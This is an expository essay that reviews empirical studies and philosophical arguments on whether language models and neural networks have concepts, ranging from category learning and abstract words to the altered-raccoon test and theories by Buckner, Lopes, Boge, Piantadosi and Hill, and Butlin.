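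More capable models still make such mistakes when the concept is unfamiliar. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three models to infer the laws of an invented world, where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, and then apply them. In five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once. In both of its failures, Claude stated the rules correctly but then dropped or distorted one while rewriting them in a form it could apply. Gemini's four failures were different, because it fell back on the ordinary law and never stated the new one.

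## Word statistics and meaning in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, so it is bound to pick up surface patterns, meaning which words occur together and how often. Researchers disagree about whether it picks up anything more. A model that defines a haiku correctly and then misjudges one may have learned only which words tend to appear in definitions of haikus.

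"Raccoon" and "skunk" may seldom appear in the same sentence, but they appear near many of the same words, such as "fur", "tail" and "nocturnal". A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. These vectors contain more information than a count of neighbouring words, but they still summarize surface patterns in text. A deep concept of a raccoon would also include the knowledge that an animal's parents matter to what it is and its colour does not, however often texts mention either.

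### Categories from shared properties

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training teaches language models to generalize by category. They taught models facts about eight invented things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", arranged in a tree of two groups of four, each containing two pairs. The members of a group shared some invented properties, and the members of a pair shared further ones. Sentences stating these properties made up about 2–4% of the training text, and the rest was ordinary text. No sentence named the groups.

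Bisder also had an extra property, "chubbles bragely", which the training text never linked to its partner, ruper. The researchers measured whether a model extended it to ruper anyway:

advantage = log p(P | ruper) − average of log p(C | ruper)

Here p(P | ruper) is the probability that bisder's extra property follows the name "ruper", and each C is the extra property of something outside the pair. If the first probability were 2% and the probability for each C were 0.5%, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

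Models with 160 million and one billion weights both gave the partner's property the higher probability. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. They could also reconstruct the whole tree from the larger model's activity for the eight names, as Saxe and colleagues' mathematics for simpler networks would predict.

The models had never been given "ruper" with this property, so they were not repeating a familiar combination of words. But the shared properties are themselves patterns in which words occur together. A system can therefore extend facts from some members of a category to others without understanding why the members resemble each other. The effect also faded once the sentences stopped, and with the same data it was weaker in larger models, perhaps because they memorized the individual facts faster.

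Language models seem to start grouping words early in training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that the behavior of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, fit whole classes of words before it fit particular words.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors of more than 40 models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, some of them from Rosch's studies in the 1970s. They clustered each model's vectors and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn a single vector for each word from the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models. These results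 suggest that little more than word statistics is needed to separate categories such as furniture and fruit.

The vectors did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but for most models these ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity between the item's vector and the category's vector. Shani and colleagues conclude that models do not capture the inner structure that makes categories useful. They may be right, but typicality is a poor measure of depth, since people rate even some odd numbers as more typical than others. The low correlation shows that the vectors do not match people's sense of what is typical, but it does not show whether the models have deep concepts.

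Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more than people do. They scored each way of grouping N items by adding two quantities. One is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The other is

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

where n is the size of each group. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and eight items in groups of their own have 3 bits. A low total means few groups with little variety inside them. The clusters from the models always had lower totals than the human categories. This comparison favours the models, because the clustering program chooses groups that keep the distances small and nobody chose the human categories that way.

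### What abstract words bring to mind

According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand even abstract words such as "justice" through what they have seen, felt and done with others. By contrast, the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept can get much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties or situations that an abstract word brings to mind. They gave the words to 21 models and sorted the answers into types, such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association. For each type, they correlated the models' share of answers with the human share across words. In a third experiment, the models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or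 to morality. The table gives average correlations.

| Task | Best model against people | One group of people against another |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and mentioned emotions and inner states less. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on the first task, and larger models did not reliably do better. The models' answers resembled one another far more than they resembled people's answers.

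The human figures come from comparing the averages of two groups, so a single person would not reach 0.97 either. The first set of nouns was also in German, and the models received English translations, but the second experiment showed almost the same gap. Part of the gap comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant, since versions without that training were moderately closer to people.

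The models' ratings show that they have much of the information they leave out of their lists. On 93 words used in both a listing and a rating task, models reached 78% of the human figure for ratings and 32% for lists. A person who responds to "justice" with "law" and "court" instead of a feeling of outrage still has the concept, and the same goes for a model. The lists are better evidence of habits of association than of understanding, unless, as grounded cognition holds, the feelings are part of the meaning.

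Xu and colleagues (2025), as cited by Chlapanis and colleagues, found that language models matched human ratings of words well in general but less well for senses and movement. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar result for the senses in their own rating task. A model that learns from text can learn about the feel of velvet only from descriptions, which leave out much that a person notices by touch.

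A model's output may understate what it represents internally. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two versions of Google's Gemma 3 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. For most of the scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, including sensory scales on which the models' own ratings were poor. When they forced the best social feature to stay highly active, the smaller model listed 14.7% more social properties. Doing the same with the feature for inner states increased properties of that type by 9.4%. The features therefore affect what the model writes, though some also respond to words outside their type.

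### Features shared across languages

Other work on internal features gives more direct evidence of whether a model represents ideas or only words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features became active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

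The surface account can explain some of this, since "small" and "petit" appear in similar contexts in their own languages and dictionaries list them together. The intervention is harder to explain, because changing one relation had the right effect on three different words. A relation that applies to any adjective in any of the languages is abstract in the sense that matters for sameness.

Also in 2025, Yang and colleagues traced how a language model continues patterns of arbitrary words, such as ABA or ABB. Some parts of the network encoded each word by its place in the pattern, others predicted which place came next, and others retrieved the word that filled it. Such a network can continue patterns of words it has never seen together. Neither finding shows how much of a model's ordinary writing depends on these mechanisms.

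### Rules of invented languages

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and many people now use it for the view that language models only recombine familiar patterns of words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong version of this view with invented languages whose correct sentences look nothing like ordinary text. The models received the rules but no examples. GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen each produced 50 answers per rule, and Qwen was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

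A model might use rare letter pairs such as "qw" just because the prompt contains them. The researchers therefore compared three prompts. In one, they asked for an ordinary story. In another, they listed rare letter pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. In the third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the answers.

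| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, but being told to use them had a very large one. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions.

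Another rule required the models to add a second, irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and mark it with "-qw". Verbs that appear close together in English are usually related in meaning. When the researchers specified that the added verb should be unrelated to the first, the vectors of the paired verbs became less similar in every model.

The hardest rules concerned translation between two invented languages. Under one rule, "-qw" marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the endings gets the tenses wrong. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but copying pieces of the prompt would also beat random strings. A second version replaced letters with digits and punctuation so that the prompt and the correct answer had no characters in common. In this version, median overlap with the correct answer, on a scale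 from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

Qwen with reasoning sometimes got a translation exactly right. It is very hard to see how patterns of neighbouring words could do this, since about 15 rules had to work together in the easier translation and 17 in the harder one. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched eight collections of training text for 19 telling phrases from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

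These results refute the strong version of the parrot view, at least for the better models. They also show how much familiar forms help, since GPT-4o did fairly well with letters but failed almost completely with digits. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with the visual puzzles when symbols replaced the digits that stood for colours. Zimmerman and colleagues did not test people, who might find following 17 rules at once just as hard.

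These results are consistent with those on abstract words. One experiment records what a model produces without explicit instructions, and the other records what it can do with them. A model can put "-qw" in all the right places and still associate justice mainly with other words. Following a rule throughout one conversation is also weak evidence of what the model has stored about raccoons.

### Extending a property from one animal to another

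Psychologists study stored concepts by telling people that robins, for example, have some unfamiliar property and then asking whether sparrows or whales have it too. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) showed 792 pairs of such arguments to 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. The pairs covered eleven effects reported in earlier research, using mammals, birds and vehicles.

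GPT-3.5 did badly, and its answers often seemed to depend on the order of the arguments. GPT-4's answers matched people's judgments that a property extends more easily to similar animals, that a typical bird is better evidence about all birds than a penguin is, and that a narrow conclusion is safer than a broad one. Its answers differed from people's on arguments such as "flies have property P, so bees have property P." People thought that adding "orangutans have property P" made this argument weaker, at least in two of the three domains. GPT-4 answered that it made the argument stronger, often with the explanation that more examples are better.

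A formula from 1990, the similarity-coverage model, reproduces all eleven effects. The strength of an argument from premises P to a conclusion c is

½ × max sim(p, c) + ½ × average of max sim(p, cᵢ)

The first part is the similarity between c and the closest premise. The second is the same quantity averaged over every member cᵢ of the smallest group that includes the premises and the conclusion. Suppose that the only insects are the fly, the bee and the ant, and that their similarities to the fly are 1, 0.7 and 0.6. The argument from flies to bees has a strength of 0.35 + 0.38 = 0.73. Adding the orangutan as a premise expands the group to all animals. If the only other animals are a dog and a fish, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the closest premise, the strength drops to 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68.

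This formula uses only similarities, so a system with only a good similarity space could show all the effects. Sobotka's small models learned the simplest of them from made-up words. GPT-4's success is therefore weak evidence that it has deep concepts. As Han and colleagues point out, GPT-4 may also have been trained on descriptions of the effects, since the paper that introduced them is famous.

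Han and colleagues' results conflict with the poor typicality scores of the word vectors. GPT-4 clearly used typicality in its answers, and its similarity ratings for pairs of animals or vehicles correlated with people's at above 0.6. When they calculated similarity from one of OpenAI's sets of vectors instead, the match was relatively poor. The two studies used different models, but vectors probably understate how well a model can rate similarity when prompted.

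A better test of depth is whether the model extends different properties differently, as Gelman and Markman's four-year-olds had begun to do with breathing and weight. Han and colleagues tried a handful of such cases. People think a hawk's liver is more likely to resemble a chicken's than a tiger's, but they expect a hawk to share a tiger's feeding habits. GPT-4 chose the chicken both times because chickens are birds. People also think that a poodle biting through wire is better evidence that German shepherds can do it than a Dobermann biting through wire, presumably because a poodle's jaw is weaker. GPT-4 chose the Dobermann as better evidence, and the Dobermann resembles the German shepherd more.

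GPT-4 did better when one animal or plant eats another. Like people, it answered that rabbits are more likely to get a property from carrots than carrots are to get one from rabbits, and its explanation was that food can pass things on to the eater. People are also more willing to extend a property to sparrows when told that fleas and butterflies share it than when told that fleas and dogs do, perhaps because fleas live on dogs. GPT-4 gave the same answer, but justified it with the false claim that birds are more closely related to insects than to mammals. These were single answers from a 2023 model, so they illustrate the test better than they describe current models.

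### Common properties and causes

Aeroplanes have both wings and passengers, but only the wings seem to be part of what makes something an aeroplane. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) reports ratings of 208 such statements on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding "because they are airplanes" to "airplanes have wings" lowered the score only from 2.9 to 2.6, while the same addition to the statement about passengers lowered it from 1.8 to 0.6. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations alone, because the two kinds of sentence have the same form.

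Properties that hold in principle are usually common, so a property's commonness is a good surface statistic for whether it holds in principle. For six older models, Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between the vectors for a thing and its property. After they accounted for how common each property was, the models hardly separated properties that hold in principle from those that are merely common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same statements that people had rated. GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction, but GPT-4 made it clearly, and for individual things its judgements correlated with people's at 0.61.

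Some of the older models' failure may come from the use of vectors, since those models never had to answer the question. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same task, and their results differed considerably. If GPT-4 learned the distinction mainly from text, learning from word statistics does not limit a model to superficial concepts. A system that distinguishes what is essential from what is merely common may predict the statistics of a large enough body of text most easily.

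In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) looked for causal knowledge behind the words "mop", "pencil" and "whistle". They used stories from a 2004 experiment with people. In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth against some spilt water. Other versions change one detail: why Jane made the object, what it is made of (a bundle of plastic bags instead of cloth, for example), what John wants, or what he does with it.

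If people understand a mop through causes, the object's material should matter more than Jane's purpose in making it. Her purpose affects the spill only through the object, so it should add little once the story describes the object. For the same reason, what John does should matter more than what he wants. People's answers mostly fitted these predictions. On the same rating scale, the correlation with people's answers was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3. When GPT-3 gave yes-or-no answers, the correlation was 0.81, although its answers fitted only four of the six predictions.

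The researchers also compared the answers to three questions: whether John wiped up the water, whether the story illustrated a mop's function, and whether "mop" was the right name. The table shows how closely the answers to each pair of questions were related. For the models, it uses the yes-or-no version.

| Questions | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and function | 0.99 | 0.95 | at least 0.93 |
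| Outcome and name | 0.64 | 0.58 | at least 0.93 |
| Function and name | 0.60 | 0.54 | at least 0.93 |

People call a thing a mop mainly because of how it is built, even if someone uses it badly. GPT-4 also distinguished how an object is built from how it is used. GPT-3 gave much the same pattern of answers whatever the question, as it would if it had only a general sense of how mop-like a story sounded. This is better evidence for GPT-4 than a single high correlation, but it covers only three household objects, and Musker and Pavlick hesitate to call the model's processing human-like.

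### The altered raccoon in words

Keil's stories about doctors altering animals and artefacts need no pictures, so a language model can take the test in nearly its original form. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave the stories to GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an openly available model. GPT-3 agreed with the human majority 49% of the time and BLOOM 42%, which is no evidence that either model has a deep concept.

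GPT-3 did better on stories that mentioned what a thing is for. Zhang and colleagues wrote new stories of this kind. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm, and the result looks like a chicken but produces no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. A changed purpose made a larger version of GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to answer that the thing had become something new, while a changed appearance added only 11 points. For BLOOM, the effect of purpose was 15 points. In further experiments with GPT-3, what a thing is made of also affected the answers more than its appearance did, and purpose affected them more than either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language alone may be enough to produce beliefs about essences.

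Word association could explain much of this result, though. The researchers used GPT-3's most frequent answer to what each thing was for as its purpose, so every story contained a phrase that the model already associated strongly with the right word. Every story also gave the false purpose before the true one, so a model could have passed by matching the last purpose described to the noun most closely associated with it.

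Han and colleagues gave the raccoon and coffeepot stories to later models, with no mention of purpose in the raccoon's case. GPT-3.5 answered that the animal was both a skunk and a raccoon. GPT-4 answered that it was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup had not changed, and that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder because it now had a different function. Keil found exactly this pattern in older children, and GPT-4's answers fit the textbook account better than those of many of Asplin's adults. Since many books and articles retell the raccoon story and its moral, GPT-4 could have learned the answer from them. Asplin's hoatzin would be a fairer test, and an invented animal with invented parents would be fairer still.

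## Whether imitating a concept amounts to having it

GPT-4 answered the raccoon story as the older children in Keil's experiments did. Whether it has the concept of a raccoon depends on how it would answer other questions and on what having a concept requires. Philosophers disagree about the requirements, so a machine can have a concept according to one theory but not another.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a concept's extension, its meaning, and a person's conception of it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, separates the extension, the collection of things that fall under the concept, from the meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A conception is the body of beliefs and remembered examples that a person attaches to the concept. A scholar of the philosopher Leibniz and someone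 who knows only his name can talk about him without confusion. They think of the same man, though their conceptions of him differ greatly.

### Categories that outlast the data

Sarah Constantin argued in 2017 that the neural networks of the time lacked concepts altogether. She distinguishes concepts from percepts, which are clusters of data that are similar by some measure. For example, a program might group together 64-by-64-pixel pictures that lie close to a picture of a stick figure. If someone replaces the camera with one that takes 128-by-128-pixel pictures, the old distances no longer apply, and the program needs another way to decide which new pictures belong with the old ones. A concept, in her sense, still works after the raw data change.

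1. Reasoning with general claims, such as "all men are mortal", requires categories that survive a change in the raw data.
2. A cluster of similar data does not survive such a change.
3. Neural networks learn clusters of similar data, and nobody knows how to make them learn anything else.
4. So existing kinds of neural network lack the categories that general reasoning requires.

Constantin also pointed out that a neural network is a simplified probability model, and that nobody knew a consistent general way to assign probabilities to statements containing "all" or "there exists". She expected progress to need a conceptual breakthrough as well as bigger networks.

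The third premise is the weak point. Engineers may not know how to write a concept into a network, but training can produce things nobody knows how to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for opposites worked in three languages whose written forms differ at least as much as two picture sizes do. People also reason about all men without assigning consistent probabilities to every such statement, so the lack of a theory doesn't imply that the ability is missing. Constantin's definition is still a good test, and many image classifiers did badly on a mild version of it, in which Jo and Bengio filtered the photographs.

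### From particular triangles to the triangle

Constantin doubted that clusters of similar data could ever amount to a concept. Empiricist philosophers, who hold that ideas come from experience, needed something like this to be possible but had trouble explaining how. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be of no particular kind of triangle, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this for implying that children must combine countless inconsistencies before they can talk about their sugar-plums. He and David Hume proposed that people reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. This requires the mind to pick suitable examples, which Hume could attribute only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

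Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that convolutional networks supply the missing mechanism. Part of this mechanism is max-pooling. For example, a filter for vertical edges might respond with 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at four neighbouring places in a picture. A max-pooling unit passes on only the largest number, 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right and the responses become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the unit still passes on 0.9, so its output omits the edge's exact position. Later filters respond to combinations of such edges, and later pooling units leave out more detail. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction because each step transforms the input into a form that depends less on differences irrelevant to the category.

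1. To have a general idea of a triangle, a mind must be able to get from varied triangles to what they have in common, and from the general idea back to suitable examples.
2. Layered networks can do both by transforming their input step by step, with little built-in knowledge of triangles.
3. So layered networks perform the kind of abstraction that empiricists attributed to the mind.

Buckner also points to AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Even without searching through future moves, its networks won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated over 100,000 games per turn. Experts explain Go in terms of abstractions such as "influence", and AlphaGo's networks seem to have learned something that served the same purpose.

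In tests with altered pictures, VGG-19 failed on silhouettes with sawtooth edges, so it had learned to ignore only some irrelevant differences. Buckner claims only that networks form categories of their own. He leaves aside concepts in a more demanding sense, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness.

### Husserl's circle

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of these networks but draws the opposite conclusion. He revives an objection to empiricism by the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. Empiricists must explain what makes the first resemblance one of colour. If they answer that both things resemble other red things seen earlier, one can ask in what respect those resemble each other, and so on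 without end. If they answer that both things are red, the explanation already uses the concept it was supposed to account for.

1. A concept has the same content each time someone uses it. Otherwise it could not take part in logical inference.
2. Convolutional networks build the contents of all their representations from similarities between examples.
3. Things are similar only in some respect, and the respect has to be the same for all of them.
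4. So an explanation of concepts by similarity assumes the sameness of content that it set out to explain.

According to this argument, a network can recognize what is triangle-like but can never think of triangles. Lopes still gives such networks a role in the mind, as part of a proposal with two systems. Statistical learning brings a mind close to a category, and this triggers a symbol in a language of thought, a system of discrete mental symbols that combine by rules.

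Lopes acknowledges the possible reply that his conditions on content are too strict, and that the success of networks shows how much they can do with approximate contents.

A more direct reply to the third premise is that the respect does have to stay the same, but a network can keep it the same without a concept. A filter for vertical edges applies the same weights everywhere in every picture, and those weights fix the respect in which it compares pictures. Training selected the weights because they reduced errors, so the regress ends in a mechanism that requires no further concept.

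A graded score for "triangle" cannot yet be used in a logical thought such as "no triangle is a square." Lopes borrows an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network recognizes pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter. The network has grouped similar pictures, but it has no concept of Jeter as one individual. Similarly, a classifier that only outputs "raccoon" cannot indicate whether two photographs show the same raccoon.

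### Steps that work for any content

Logic requires steps that work for any subject. Anyone who infers from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" that Abe flies can make the same inference about trains or viruses. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls such a step non-content-specific. A classifier's step from a pattern of activity to the label "train" is content-specific, because it is reliable only if that pattern tends to come from pictures of trains, and the same step would not work for cherries.

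1. Human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them.
2. A basic trained network performs only content-specific computation, at the level of its patterns of activity.
3. So a basic network lacks part of what makes human concepts useful.

Relying entirely on trained responses has a practical disadvantage. Suppose an animal's best move depends on which of ten things it saw at each of the last five steps. There are 100,000 possible histories, and a system with only trained responses might need a suitable one for each. A system that stores what it saw can apply a single procedure to whatever it retrieves. This takes extra processing each time, so fast, specialized responses are also useful.

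Shea makes clear that his conclusion doesn't apply to all networks. Engineers can give a network a memory store and a general procedure for using it, and a network can also learn this capacity. One such network could identify which item played a given role in a story even when the answer went against the correlations in its training data. The mechanism that Yang and colleagues found for continuing patterns such as ABA suggests that language models learn something similar.

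### Concept proxies

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) defines part of a network as a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks T, if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in T but not in at least one task outside T. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for a person, though only because its designers built it in. Neural networks are unusual in developing proxies by themselves.

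The concepts he compares these proxies with are fairly modest, and some animals could have them. A dog that treats another dog as a hunting partner on one occasion and a threat on another can combine its representations in different ways. The parrot Alex answered questions about whether objects had the same colour or shape, including colours that were new to the test. Such concepts are stable enough to reuse, but whoever has them can also enrich them by connecting them to other meaningful concepts.

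Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues found units whose activity correlated with trees, and as they switched off more of these units, the network drew fewer trees. The units therefore had a causal role much like that of a concept. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to the pictures.

1. A concept of a bed connects with other meaningful concepts, such as that of a bedroom.
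2. In the network, what stands for a bed also connects with greyish-violet smudges, which mean nothing.
3. Learned correlations between patterns of pixels explain this at least as well as concepts do.
4. So it is better to credit the network with a proxy for a bed than with the concept.

A defender could reply that the network also has a concept of a greyish-violet smudge, but Boge thinks this stretches the word "concept" too far. Bau and colleagues' repair of the pictures suggests a better reply. When they switched off the units responsible for the smudges, the pictures improved, so the smudges may have been a separate fault and not part of how the network represented beds. The definition also needs some limit on which failures count. People misapply their concepts too, and if a single failure outside T made a concept a proxy, most human concepts would be proxies.

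Evidence from patients suggests one way to set that limit. People with Alzheimer's disease who cannot name a particular thing also tend to fail at sorting it, defining it or matching it to a picture, as they would if all these tasks relied on a single concept that they had lost. The language models in the potemkin study were not consistent across tasks in this way. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, recommends borrowing tests from research on infants, animals and patients, and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

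Proxies can also surpass human concepts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintended cues, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through shortcuts. Boge describes an opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by using real features that no human has a concept for. His paper opens by remarking that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had improved prediction without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. The experience of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves suggests that people can sometimes learn such features, but there is no guarantee that they will.

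### Meaning from relations between ideas

Boge asks whether a representation connects with other meaningful ones. On conceptual role theory, meaning consists mostly of those connections. The theory matters most for language models because of Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus might use "coconut" perfectly in conversation, but if it had to find a coconut, it would not know which object to pick.

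1. To know what a word means, one must be able to connect it to things in the world.
2. A model trained only on text has no such connection.
3. So a model trained only on text does not know what words mean.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. Even a postage stamp need not look like one. A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. What makes something a stamp is, very roughly, that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a new way to pay, everyone could see at once that they would buy stamps. This suggests an argument in favour of language models:

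1. The meaning of a concept depends largely on its relations to other concepts.
2. People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains information about those relations.
3. Language models' internal states reproduce many of the relations.
4. So language models have part of the meaning of many concepts.

The altered raccoon is a central case by this standard, since the answer depends on how "raccoon" relates to "parents" and "colour". The theory also allows a concept to be more or less rich. People had a concept of water before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and chemistry enriched that concept. Piantadosi and Hill accept that models lack much of what people have, including sensory experience and the goals that lead people to speak.

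The third premise most needs checking. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text with working out gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. The orbit experiments give reason to doubt this analogy, because the original network predicted accurately without learning the force. Similarly, a model trained to predict text may not learn the human concepts that left traces in it. Piantadosi and Hill agree that a model's design and training task can't settle whether it has learned them, and that researchers have to examine its internal states.

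### Concepts borrowed from other speakers

Most people who talk about viruses know very little about them. According to social externalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, the word "virus" still refers to viruses when they use it, because they belong to a community that includes experts and would accept correction from those experts. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but he must have the concept of arthritis to be wrong about it.

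The philosopher Patrick Butlin applies this theory to machines in his work on sharing concepts with them. On his account, a machine shares a human concept if its own concept refers to the same thing and does so because of the common language. This is a weaker requirement than applying the concept as people do in new cases.

1. A speaker can get a concept's content from other speakers, despite an incomplete or mistaken understanding.
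2. A chatbot could meet the same conditions, for example by changing how it uses a word when a user corrects it.
3. So a chatbot could have human concepts despite never having seen or felt anything.

Never having had a headache may not prevent a medical chatbot from understanding the word. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English, including words for things she could not see. Butlin does require more than the right words. The machine must be able to recombine its representations, so that if it can represent red skin and a green plant, it can also represent green skin. Its purpose must also concern the world. A medical chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with a patient, so it needs to represent skin and rashes. GPT-3's job was to continue text, and Butlin thinks it needed to represent only words to do that.

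That last step is open to doubt, because representing the world may be the best way to continue text about it. The boundary is also harder to draw now that developers further train language models to be useful assistants. A more basic objection is that this theory makes concepts too easy to have. If the man with the sore thigh has the concept of arthritis, then someone can have a concept and still misapply it, and a machine could have the concept of a haiku while misjudging many haiku.

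*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) points out that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and that training a network to classify images doesn't create that need. Language models differ because the text they learn from is itself communication.

### What a set of examples leaves open

All these theories need evidence about what a particular network represents. Researchers usually look for a concept by choosing examples of it, but Räz argues that examples cannot fully specify a meaning. Many concepts can cover the same examples and differ elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found units that responded to aeroplanes in a network trained to recognize scenes such as airfields and hangars. The network may have learned the concept of an aeroplane, or it may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both would give the same result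 on nearly every photograph of an airfield. Quine raised the same difficulty about interpreting the words of an unknown language.

In a popular method, researchers collect pictures with and without a basketball, train a probe to tell the two sets apart, and test whether pushing the network's activity in the direction the probe finds changes the network's answers. But if the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for orange, as Freiesleben (2023) observes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Räz thinks that artificial pictures and a combination of methods would help somewhat. Researchers could, for example, generate basketballs of every colour, though shape and markings would still occur together.

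Freiesleben also sets a stricter standard for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must change how the network performs tasks that depend on the concept. The evidence for single units often falls short. Bau and colleagues measured how well the area where a unit was active matched the area a person had labelled:

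match = area of overlap / total area covered by either

A unit counted as a detector if the match exceeded 0.04. If the unit and the aeroplane each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the match is 8/192, or just over 0.04. One network had up to 37 "aeroplane" units by this measure. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

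This is evidence against concepts stored in single units, but not against concepts spread over many units. Freiesleben argues more broadly that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. He reasons that engineers could not routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks if the networks had learned only accidents of their training data, and that adversarial changes to their inputs would not fool them if they had learned all and only human concepts. But the success of reused networks shows only that their features are reliable. The evidence that some of those features are human concepts comes largely from methods that depend on chosen examples, so the problem Räz raises applies to it too.

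### Two machines under each theory

The theories imply different conclusions about the same machines. The table shows what each implies about a convolutional network that correctly labels photographs of raccoons and a language-model assistant that correctly answers the question about the raccoon story.

| Account | Photograph classifier | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | Has a percept unless its category survives a change of data | Has a concept if its category survives such a change |
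| Buckner | Has a category of its own, not a public concept | Not covered by his argument |
| Lopes | Recognizes only what is raccoon-like | Needs symbols that can take part in logic |
| Shea | Has only the content-specific half | Could have both halves, if its inferences work for any animal |
| Boge | Has a proxy | Has a proxy if it fails on related tasks |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Has very little, since its label has few relations to others | Has part of the concept |
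| Butlin | Lacks the concept, since it does not take part in a language | Could have it, even if it makes many mistakes |

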